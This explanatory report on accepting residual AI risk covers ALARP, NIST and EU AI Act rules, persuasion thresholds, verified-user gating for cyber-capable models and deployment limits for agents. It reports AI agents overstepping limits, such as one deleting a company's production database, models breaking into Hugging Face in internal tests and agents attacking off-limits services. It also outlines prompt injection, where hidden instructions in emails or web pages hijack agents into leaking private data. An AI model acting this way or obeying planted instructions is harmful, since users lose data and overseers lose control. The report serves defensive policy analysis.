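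Feakins and colleagues want developers to record all this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. They criticise the AI industry's early safety cases for relying too heavily on tests just before release. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of the decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in testing. They also warn against "paper safety", in which the safety case is used only to approve what the company has already decided to do.

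One of their examples shows why the owner needs to consider how reducing one risk affects others. A model learns facts relevant to weapons from its training data, and developers cannot remove them all. They can train the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, then add further training to catch more of them. But training on human feedback can also make a model sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. The owner may decide to accept more sycophancy in exchange for a lower weapons risk, but a team that looked only at weapons would make that trade without noticing.

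### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety regulation requires a company to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The company may stop only when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. To decline a safeguard, it must therefore show that the safeguard would cost well above the value of the harm it would prevent. The law does not set a single ratio between the two.

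Suppose a scanner for hidden instructions would prevent £50,000 of harm a year and cost £60,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. Under ALARP the company should probably buy it, because it costs only slightly more than the harm it prevents. If the scanner cost £5 million, the company could decline it and accept the risk.

The ALARP test works well when a safeguard barely reduces a system's usefulness. An agent on a routine task hardly ever needs permission to delete production data, so ALARP requires its owner to withhold that permission. The test is harder to apply when the safeguard weakens the capability that makes the system useful. Slowing a persuasive chatbot to a human debater's pace would make it less persuasive, but also worse at explaining things. Whether that loss is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk depends on the value of a good explanation and the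 harm of misleading a voter, and there is no agreed way to measure either. ALARP at least puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop reducing the risk.

ALARP, the rule that risks should be kept "as low as reasonably practicable", also works poorly for catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of human extinction would seem to make the severity infinite, and they offer ALARP to ease this problem. But if the harm is infinite, no effort to prevent it is disproportionate, and a developer could never release anything. A workable rule also needs a limit on how much risk of catastrophe anyone may accept, whatever the benefits.

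### What the rules require

In the United States, the main guidance is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), NIST emphasises that residual risk affects users and communities as well as the organisation that deploys the system. It asks organisations to document the risk, tell people about it, monitor it and compare it with an explicit tolerance.

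Accepting a risk is one of four responses in NIST's framework, along with mitigating, transferring and avoiding it. If a risk is unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring, NIST recommends that development and deployment stop until someone can manage it. But NIST leaves risk tolerance to organisations, regulators and industry norms, so two companies could follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same agent. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adds more specific advice for large developers, who should set tolerance thresholds, record which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did, and publish much of this.

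The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable" (Article 9(5); current text in the European Commission's *Article 9*). Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control those they cannot eliminate. They must also give deploying organisations the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. They have to test the system against metrics and probability thresholds they defined in advance, and review the risks throughout the system's life.

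The article sets no standard for what is acceptable. Article 9(3) also limits the duty to risks that better design or technical information can reasonably reduce. On a strict reading, this would exempt a hazard that no redesign could reduce at all, though few hazards are like that. Better training has made even prompt injection much rarer.

Lawyers have argued about the standard since the law was a draft. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* calls the Commission's original approach to acceptability unworkable and supports amendments that would have taken reasonableness, costs and benefits into account. The final text uses the word "reasonably" in Article 9(3), but Article 9(5) still requires risk reduction as far as technically feasible and does not mention cost. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting "acceptable residual risk" using ALARP,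 precaution and proportionality. Under this reading, a court could let a provider omit a safeguard if its cost were grossly disproportionate.

No provider has to comply with Article 9 yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 9 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Annex III includes hiring, so the assistant that scores CVs would be covered. It also includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but would usually not cover a general chatbot that happens to be persuasive.

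The most capable general-purpose models have separate obligations under the Act, and their developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The voluntary code comes closer to the engineers' procedure. For each large-scale risk, the developer normally defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must explain how the tiers show that the risk is acceptable, and add a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests miss some abilities or someone gets around the safeguards. It may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

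Before release, the developer also sends the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies its decision in detail. The report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, so a later review has something definite to check. It is unclear whether anyone can measure the remaining risk well enough to verify such a report. The code also has a narrow reach. In a statement with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the code's drafting wrote that they expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have these obligations. The chapter covers models, not the systems built on them, so a small firm that builds a browser agent on another company's model will usually fall outside it.

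### When a remaining risk is acceptable

Van Lier and colleagues tried to supply the missing definition. They wrote about robots that keep learning once in use and left systems based on language models to future work, but most of their reasoning applies to both. They compare such a robot to a playground, where children will fall however good the design, so the builder keeps the heights low and the ground soft. They argue that the remaining risk is acceptable only if it is limited, publicly justified and open to revision.

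A risk is limited if there are credible bounds on the harm. Likelihood and severity matter, and so do the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, how long the effects last, whether anyone can reverse them, and whether small harms could add up to a large one. A fairly frequent failure that is easy to repair may be more tolerable than a rare catastrophe. For example, a backup that a coding agent cannot delete greatly limits the harm the agent can do, because people can restore the data it destroys.

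A developer can't justify a risk just by showing that people tolerate it. Van Lier and colleagues distinguish acceptance by a market or a majority from ethical acceptability, since people may accept a technology because they lack information or a realistic alternative. A small risk can still be unfair if it falls entirely on workers or vulnerable users. The justification therefore has to cover who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it and who can get protection or redress.

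The decision must also be open to revision, because circumstances change. Playground equipment that was once safe now burns children in hotter summers. Similarly, when Anthropic tried stronger attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, far more of them succeeded than in its first tests. Anyone who had accepted the risk based on the first tests would have needed to reconsider, and to have a way to withdraw or restrict the product. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because anyone can download their trained parameters and the developer cannot recall the copies.

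### How developers have treated persuasion

Persuasion is a good test of these ideas because leading developers have disagreed about whether to track it. Until April 2025, it was one of four frontier risk categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for. OpenAI then removed it, saying that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria for severe harm and that it would rely on other measures, including investigating misuse and prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning.

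*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. To qualify for OpenAI's framework, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI does not explain why the categories it leaves out do not meet these criteria.

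The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest which criteria persuasion might not meet. Persuasion is measurable, and an AI that beats champion debaters is arguably new. But it is hard to trace thousands of deaths to a chatbot's arguments, and most of the AI's effect on attitudes faded within months. These last two points favour OpenAI's position. However, a temporary effect can still do lasting harm, because an election result stands even if voters later change their minds.

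Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 as a "critical capability level", a threshold for abilities that could lead to severe harm. Google DeepMind (2026) said it wanted to track models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour through direct conversation. One of its studies measured participants' attitudes and behaviour with no AI, with a model explicitly instructed to steer them, and with a model given no such instructions. The company also tested Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation. In March 2026 it still described the threshold as exploratory.

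In Stelling and colleagues' comparison of twelve companies, only Google DeepMind covered harmful manipulation as well as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. But it had not stated how much risk it would accept, and it associated its thresholds with a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. None of the companies expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none documented how it had chosen its tolerance.

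The EU code narrows the disagreement by requiring signatories to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and to set measurable capability tiers for each. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from leading developers. OpenAI and Google both signed in 2025, so OpenAI has committed to setting tiers for a risk it had removed from its own framework three months before the code appeared. If a developer set a tier at the level of an expert human persuader, its best models would probably have passed it already. The developer would then have to define a higher tier and explain why the present level of risk is acceptable.

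OpenAI's usage rules help limit deliberate misuse, since OpenAI can close a campaigner's account. They do much less for someone whom a chatbot misleads in ordinary conversation, because nobody has broken a rule. They also don't specify how persuasive a model would have to be before OpenAI reconsidered. Google DeepMind's threshold is vague, but it at least gives the company an occasion to look again. OpenAI may be right that persuasion is not yet a severe risk, but it would be more likely to notice a change if it kept persuasion on the list.

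### When other people bear the risk

The main objection to this approach is that whoever accepts a risk is often not the one who bears it. A developer earns money from an agent, while other people may lose data or privacy. PocketOS's customers had not chosen the agent that caused a 30-hour outage. Someone who writes a confidential email has no say in whether the recipient lets a browser agent read it. A voter who never uses a chatbot still has to live with the election result if chatbots sway other voters.

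User consent is a reasonable justification for the remaining risk when a programmer understands the danger and runs an agent on their own files. It is a weak justification when users had little information or no real alternative, and it does not cover people who never agreed to the risk.

The comparison with driving supports acceptance only when someone outside the company has a say in the criterion. Defenders of acceptance can also point out that pedestrians bear some of the risk of other people's driving, but governments set minimum safety standards for cars, and courts can award compensation to the injured. Current AI rules give outsiders little say. NIST leaves the tolerance largely to organisations, and signatories to the EU code write their own risk tiers, though the code requires them to describe whether outsiders, including governments, influence their decisions. Stelling and colleagues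 found almost no sign that companies sought outside guidance or public input when they set their tolerances.

A better reply is that refusal can also harm people who had no say. If a developer withholds a tool that finds software flaws, a hospital's patients may suffer from an attack that the tool could have prevented. Either way, someone has to decide for others. This is a good argument against treating refusal as the safe default, but it does not make the developer the right judge, because the developer profits from release and so has a reason to overestimate the benefits.

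Naming a risk owner shows who has to answer for the decision, but an owner who works for the developer shares its interests. Feakins and colleagues say that regulators, users and developers all need to decide how much residual risk to tolerate. Van Lier and colleagues propose a group of practitioners, regulators, ethicists and other stakeholders for each setting where people will use a system. The group could accept the risk, reject it or ask for further reductions first. This seems workable for an agent in a hospital, where it is fairly clear whom to invite. It is much harder for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, since no group obviously represents everyone it might persuade.

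The objection therefore matters more in some cases than in others. A company can reasonably accept the risk that an agent will delete its own files. It has less right to accept that risk for its customers, who should at least know about it and have some way to recover their losses. A chatbot developer has hardly any right to accept, for a whole electorate, the risk that its product will mislead voters.

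## Giving the capability only to verified users

A developer that is unwilling to accept a risk on everyone's behalf can release the capability only to people it has reason to trust, much as pharmacies sell aspirin to anyone but require a prescription for morphine. AI companies use this approach, called capability gating, mainly for hacking skills, because defenders and attackers often send exactly the same request and the developer has to judge who is sending it.

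OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. A defender may want a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, to check that a patch closes it. An attacker wants the same program to break into unpatched websites. If a model treats all users alike, it can't help the defender without also helping the attacker.

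OpenAI's solution was to give different users different answers. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit and offered safer substitutes, such as a scanner for vulnerable software versions. The same model wrote the exploit for a user OpenAI had vetted, but refused when that user then asked it to try the exploit on a live web address. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for a smaller group, built the attack and tested it on a local server.

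Knowing a user's name isn't enough to decide whether the model should help them attack a live website. A professional tester may attack a client's website with the client's permission, but not a stranger's, and the model has no access to the contract. The developer therefore needs to know what work the user does and whose systems they have permission to attack.

### How the gate works

Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, an individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both kinds of applicant describe their security work and how they will use Claude.

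Applicants who want help with attacks have to prove more. A company's in-house red team has to document the company's security programme, name who leads it and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The team also needs evidence of its skill, such as professional certificates, conference talks or a redacted test report, and a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough.

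Anthropic and OpenAI then place successful applicants in tiers. Higher tiers get fewer refusals in return for stricter checks.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work the model will help with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming suspected flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, with up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools |
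| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only, with up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Much the same defensive work as Defense Access |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Authorised break-in tests and controlled research into flaws |

Anyone who steals a verified account also gets its permissions, so both companies set rules for account security. OpenAI requires individual members to have a physical security key, a small device that proves the right person is signing in. Anthropic requires red teams to use company-controlled devices and run background checks on their members.

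Monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic normally keeps members' data, has people review warnings from its automated systems, and can narrow or withdraw access. Some uses remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

Unverified users get a model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on its public models as conservative enough to block most cyber work, though anyone can still use Claude to review code or patch a known flaw.

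The tiers differ greatly in how much help they give with advanced techniques. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is reserved for Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue helps with more routine defensive work, but it gives an honest researcher hardly more help with advanced techniques than the public gets.

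### Anthropic's route and OpenAI's

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, warning that it could power cyberattacks if software makers couldn't test their defences first. Anthropic instead gave the model to the members of Project Glasswing, which included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). The project started with roughly 50 partners, and in June Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries.

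Anthropic chose partners whose software many other people depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. The company also conceded that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. It was not yet willing to release them generally because it lacked safeguards that were strong and precise enough, and it knew of no other developer that had them.

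OpenAI aimed for a much larger group from the start. It already had its Trusted Access for Cyber programme when it introduced the more permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber in April. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI argued that the best defensive tools should not be limited to a few organisations, since almost everyone depends on software.

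Anthropic kept the whole model from the public, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone but restricted how much it would help with hacking. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, not to be more skilled.

The UK AI Security Institute's results from that spring suggest that the underlying skills were similar. The institute gave models a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reported in May that Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. No model before Mythos had finished. Ten runs are too few to show that either model was better, and both scores were soon surpassed when OpenAI reported 7 of 10 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

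OpenAI's approach reached more defenders than Anthropic's, which left most of them without the model. However, OpenAI's approach relied on the public model's refusals withstanding attempts to trick it, a danger that Anthropic's approach avoided.

The companies' approaches have since become more similar. In August OpenAI reorganised its programme into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older verification scheme to create its three tiers, and opened them to applications. Google also gave vetted defenders first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model in September.

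On 5 November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model it trained to find flaws in systems that a researcher has permission to test. At first, only selected Daybreak Red customers could use it, and by default their requests had to come from approved networks (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). OpenAI planned to extend access to all Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks.

For individuals, the companies' positions have partly reversed. An independent researcher who qualifies for Anthropic's lowest tier can use its Mythos models with reduced safeguards. At the end of November, OpenAI still applied its standard safeguards when Daybreak Blue members used GPT-6.2 Astra, and individuals could not apply for Red.

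Gating has helped defenders find many flaws. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic thinks the true number is much higher because only some partners answered its survey. But a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it, and checking and patching flaws takes longer than finding them. In October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The number of vulnerabilities found also doesn't measure how many attackers the gate kept out.

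### The US government's part

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that gives officials a role in deciding who gets early access to advanced AI models, if the developer agrees. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the order forbids mandatory licensing of AI models. Under the order, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must develop a classified test for advanced hacking skills. The government then invites the developer of any model that reaches the test's threshold to share it with officials for up to 30 days before release and to work with them on choosing its first users.

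Days after Anthropic unveiled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both models offline to comply. On 26 June the administration let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, only customers the administration had approved could use GPT-5.6 Sol. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that there were roughly 20 of these customers and that OpenAI had not named any of them.

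Fable 5 stayed offline even though Anthropic had presented it as the safer of its two models. This may have made sense, since a weaker model for the public can be riskier than a stronger one for a few vetted users. But Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, said that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the government's action against Anthropic. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that political appointees were choosing companies one by one without any law, process or oversight.

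OpenAI complied but said that such government control over access should not become the long-term default. Its cooperation was formally voluntary, but refusing would have been hard because the government had forced a rival's models offline two weeks earlier.

These restrictions were temporary. By October a successor to Fable 5 was generally available, and OpenAI now lists GPT-5.6 Sol among its ordinary models. But in early December Anthropic was still reviewing every application for its top tier, Specialized Access, together with US officials, and it had no target for how long a review should take.

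Officials can help with these reviews because they may know that an applicant has links to a hostile state, and they have less reason than Anthropic to favour a good customer. But they also have political interests, and a foreign electricity company could reasonably worry that it won't get a fair hearing. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. Publishing the criteria and allowing appeals would do more to answer Trahan's objection, which applies to any secret selection, however good the choices.

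### Withholding a model altogether

The strictest form of restricted access is to give the capability to nobody outside the company. OpenAI did this briefly in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. It delayed the release, strengthened its protections and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

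By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had planned to limit the model's most advanced hacking functions to a group of testers at first. The public therefore got the model about a month late, with some of its abilities restricted.

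A model kept in-house can still do harm. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, with no customer involved. A withheld model can also be stolen, and defenders can't use it. Its developer may end up with a hacking tool that nobody else can inspect or defend against.

Withholding a model prevents outsiders from misusing it as long as it stays secure, and gives the developer time to test it. This works best as a pause with a stated condition for ending it, such as the model reaching a particular level of resistance to misuse. Without such a condition, commercial pressure is likely to determine when the pause ends. If a model is too dangerous even for internal use, the company also needs to restrict its own staff's use or stop training it.

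### What gating costs honest users

Gating a capability inevitably turns away some people who would have used it well. In August 2026, Axios reported that many cyber defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models (*OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*). In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the German security blogger van de Meer describes Claude Opus 5.5 stopping mid-session because a classifier, an automated filter, had flagged the work as cyber-related. A weaker model took over. These filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so they can stop someone who never asked about hacking.

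Van de Meer applied for verification the same day. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and anyone it turns down can apply again after seven days. The target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but reviews have been taking longer because of high demand. A company in the middle of an attack can't wait that long, so security teams should apply before they need the access.

Even approved users meet refusals, although OpenAI has greatly reduced them. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of the advanced requests in one test, and GPT-5.6-Cyber later completed 95.0%. Better models can therefore reduce refusals for approved users, but they do little for honest people without approval.

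Small organisations and individuals have more reason to complain than large firms, because Glasswing started with some of the richest companies in the world and established firms can much more easily supply certificates and audit reports. Starting with large firms is reasonable if only 50 organisations can have a model, because giving it to those whose software runs on millions of computers protects far more people than a lottery would. This argument weakens as the programmes grow, because attackers also target small hospitals and town councils.

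Both companies have offered money and free services to make up for this. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes a commitment that includes $1 billion in subsidised access, as well as training and technical help. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), and offers open-source projects free security scans.

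Subsidies help people who qualify but can't afford to pay, so they don't help an independent tester whom the rules exclude from the higher tiers. Anthropic has a separate route for small testing firms, which need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers and a recent piece of evidence from a client or a test. This seems a reasonable compromise, though it excludes talented researchers who work alone.

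Verified users also give up privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance to use Claude without its filters. The data can be very sensitive, since a record of a security test may describe unfixed weaknesses, which would make it valuable to a thief or a competitor.

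A dispute over Daybreak data showed how easily users can lose trust. In late October OpenAI began telling Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had set their accounts not to share it. Some members feared OpenAI would train models on their work and compete with them. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, replied that members could still opt out of having their work used for training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse, according to *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026).

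That distinction is sensible, because a developer can't detect misuse without seeing some of what users do. But members have to trust OpenAI to keep the two uses apart, and its first message didn't clearly distinguish them. Storing the data elsewhere could reduce the problem. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep their data in cloud storage they control, and it already exempts some organisations from data retention. Individual researchers have less protection because these exemptions are only for organisations.

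When private companies decide who gets access, applicants also may not know why they were refused. OpenAI considers factors such as identity, risk, intended use and an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider "cybersecurity ecosystem". These criteria are vague enough to justify almost any decision. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* guide was more specific. Anthropic may refuse an organisation because it can't verify the organisation's identity, because a government could force the organisation to share its access, or because the organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies.

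A developer has some reason not to explain each decision in detail, since a rejected attacker could use the explanation to write a better application. It could still publish how many applications it receives, how many it approves and how often it reverses a refusal. Outsiders could then see whether it treats small firms or foreign applicants worse than others, without learning how to pass verification.

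### Why gating suits hacking better than browsing

Restricting a capability to verified users protects against deliberate misuse by users. With browsing agents, though, the attacker is usually a stranger who writes a web page or an email and has no account with the developer, so verification doesn't screen them out. A verified user's agent can still read the hostile page and follow instructions hidden in it. Verification would keep some potential victims from using the agent, but it wouldn't protect those who do.

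An identity check might deter the few people who want to use a browser agent for fraud, but shoppers have no credentials that prove they are honest. For security testers, a developer can check professional qualifications, public records of discovered flaws and contracts that define what a tester may attack. Even if hundreds of thousands of organisations and people need advanced hacking tools, that is far fewer than the hundreds of millions who use chatbots and browsers.

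Verifying users would address only some of the risks of persuasion. A developer could require a political campaign to identify itself before it runs thousands of automated conversations. The same check would not protect someone whom a chatbot misleads in an ordinary conversation, because that person is both the user and the victim. Code execution is similar. Verification can keep out someone who wants to write an attack, but PocketOS, which lost its database, would probably have passed any identity check.

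Verified hackers' tools can still cause accidents, so OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only what a researcher has authorised. Riley describes a test that gave the model a difficult task alongside other services that were easy to break into but off limits. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of the graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber when it was given the instructions.

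## Limiting where the function runs and what it may do

When a hazard can't be removed from an AI system because it comes from the capability itself, deployment restrictions can still limit where the system runs and what it may do. Many cities treat lorries this way. A lorry's size and weight make it useful but also dangerous to cyclists, so these cities keep lorries off certain streets or out of the centre at busy hours. Deployment restrictions apply to every user, so they can help where identity checks cannot, such as when a stranger hijacks an honest person's browser agent.

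A fixed limit also works when the model's judgement fails. An agent that has no way to send email can't forward a user's mail to an attacker, however cleverly the attacker words the instruction. Training and filters only make the theft less likely. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Willison (2025) is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security. Attackers can keep trying until they find an attack that the product misses.

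At the mildest, a developer can leave out one of an agent's powers, or a user can deny the agent access to their accounts. An employer or a website can go further and block the agent, and a regulator can take the model off the market.

### Taking one power away from an agent

David C recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. The rule came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who emails the user can't open the user's files, so the assistant shouldn't be able to open them while it reads that email. David C argues that a developer should assume an injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

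The rule is awkward for an inbox, which mixes many people's text. An assistant summarizing the morning's mail might read messages from the user's boss, their bank and three strangers, so it would have only a stranger's privileges for the whole job. A developer could split the work into separate sessions, but that would make it harder for the assistant to connect one message with another.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data. Companies have promptly fixed most of the leaks that researchers reported in their products, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. But a user who connects one company's email tool to another's web tool can recreate the combination, and neither company can then prevent the theft. Willison advises such users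 to avoid the combination entirely.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers and extends it beyond theft. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

A person or another reliable check must supervise any agent that needs all three properties. Because the third property includes changing things, the rule also covers a hijacked agent that deletes files or buys something.

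Meta's main example is an assistant that reads a user's email and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a spam message could make it send the user's private mail to the attacker. A developer can prevent this by removing any one of the properties, but the tasks the user loses depend on which one.

| Power removed | Tasks lost | Harm that stops | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading strangers' mail: the assistant sees only messages from approved senders | Handling new customers' enquiries, job applications and anything else from an unknown address | A stranger can't plant instructions | Someone who takes over a friend's account still can |
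| Private data: the assistant works in a separate mailbox without the user's old mail, contacts or files | Summarising the user's inbox, and replies that depend on earlier correspondence | An attacker can't steal the user's private mail | A hijacked assistant can still send spam or scams |
| Sending freely: the assistant writes drafts, or sends only to approved addresses | Replying to new people while the user is asleep or busy | A hijacked assistant can't forward mail to the attacker | Summaries can mislead, and the user may send a bad draft without checking it |

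For most people the last option is probably the least limiting, since the assistant still does most of the reading and writing. Willison also considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three powers to restrict without making a system far less useful. Removing access to private data makes little sense for a personal assistant, because the mail is private, but it would suit a museum's enquiry desk that answers from a public leaflet. Someone who uses the assistant only for a project with five colleagues could easily do without mail from strangers.

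Blocking every route by which data can leave is harder than removing a system's ability to send messages. Data can also leave when a program loads an image from an outside website or when a user clicks a link. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without approval. Opening one of these emails could leak the user's files, because the email could load images from an attacker's site.

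Meta suggests different combinations for other jobs. A travel assistant can search the web and use private details if it asks before it books anything. A research agent can visit any website if its browser isn't logged in to the user's accounts. An agent's powers can also change partway through a job. For example, it can research on the open web, then lose its outside connection before it opens the company's internal systems.

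The Rule of Two does little about mistakes, as Meta acknowledges. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that can change production systems but reads only material from trusted authors. That agent satisfies the rule but could still delete a database by accident, as PocketOS's agent did. Meta also concedes that some popular uses won't fit the rule, such as an agent that works in the background with nobody available to supervise it.

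### Limits that users can set

Users can impose similar limits themselves when developers haven't. OpenAI advises people who use the agent in its Atlas browser to keep it logged out of their accounts unless a task requires a login, and then to sign in only to the sites it needs. For example, an agent comparing hotel prices doesn't need access to the user's email. Keeping it logged out prevents a hostile hotel page from making it read that email, though it also means the agent can't use the user's loyalty points.

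OpenAI also recommends narrow instructions. Telling an agent to review a user's email and take whatever action is needed gives it a lot of freedom, which makes it easier for hidden text to influence what it does. Asking for a reply to one particular message is safer. OpenAI doesn't claim that narrow instructions remove the risk, and they work less well than logging out because the agent still has the same powers.

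For coding agents, Willison recommends that any passwords or access keys the agent can see belong to a separate account with no access to live systems and a strict spending limit. An attacker who steals the keys can then do only limited damage. This also protects against mistakes, so it covers some of what the Rule of Two leaves out.

Some limits are optional settings, such as Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began offering to ordinary ChatGPT users in June 2026. It uses fixed rules, rather than a model's judgement, to restrict network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. A hidden instruction can still reach ChatGPT and make an answer wrong. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said that the mode wasn't meant for everyone, because it makes ChatGPT less useful, but that the trade-off was worthwhile for people at higher risk. A journalist with confidential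 sources might reasonably turn it on.

All these limits work only if users know about them. Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode but inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect robustly against a determined thief. People who have never heard of prompt injection are unlikely to look for the setting, so the defaults matter more than advice to change them.

### Employers and banks that block agents

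An organisation can also ban the agent entirely. In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers until they could adequately manage the risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists the firm's reasons, which include prompt injection, stolen passwords and the loss of company data to the AI provider's cloud. Gartner also worried about ordinary errors, such as an agent booking the wrong flights, and about employees telling the browser to complete their security training.

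The advice covers more than agents that act. According to Thurrott's *Gartner*, the firm's definition of an AI browser includes a sidebar that can summarise the page a user is reading. Summarising a confidential page can send its contents to the cloud. A company worried only about unwanted actions could turn off the agent and keep the summaries.

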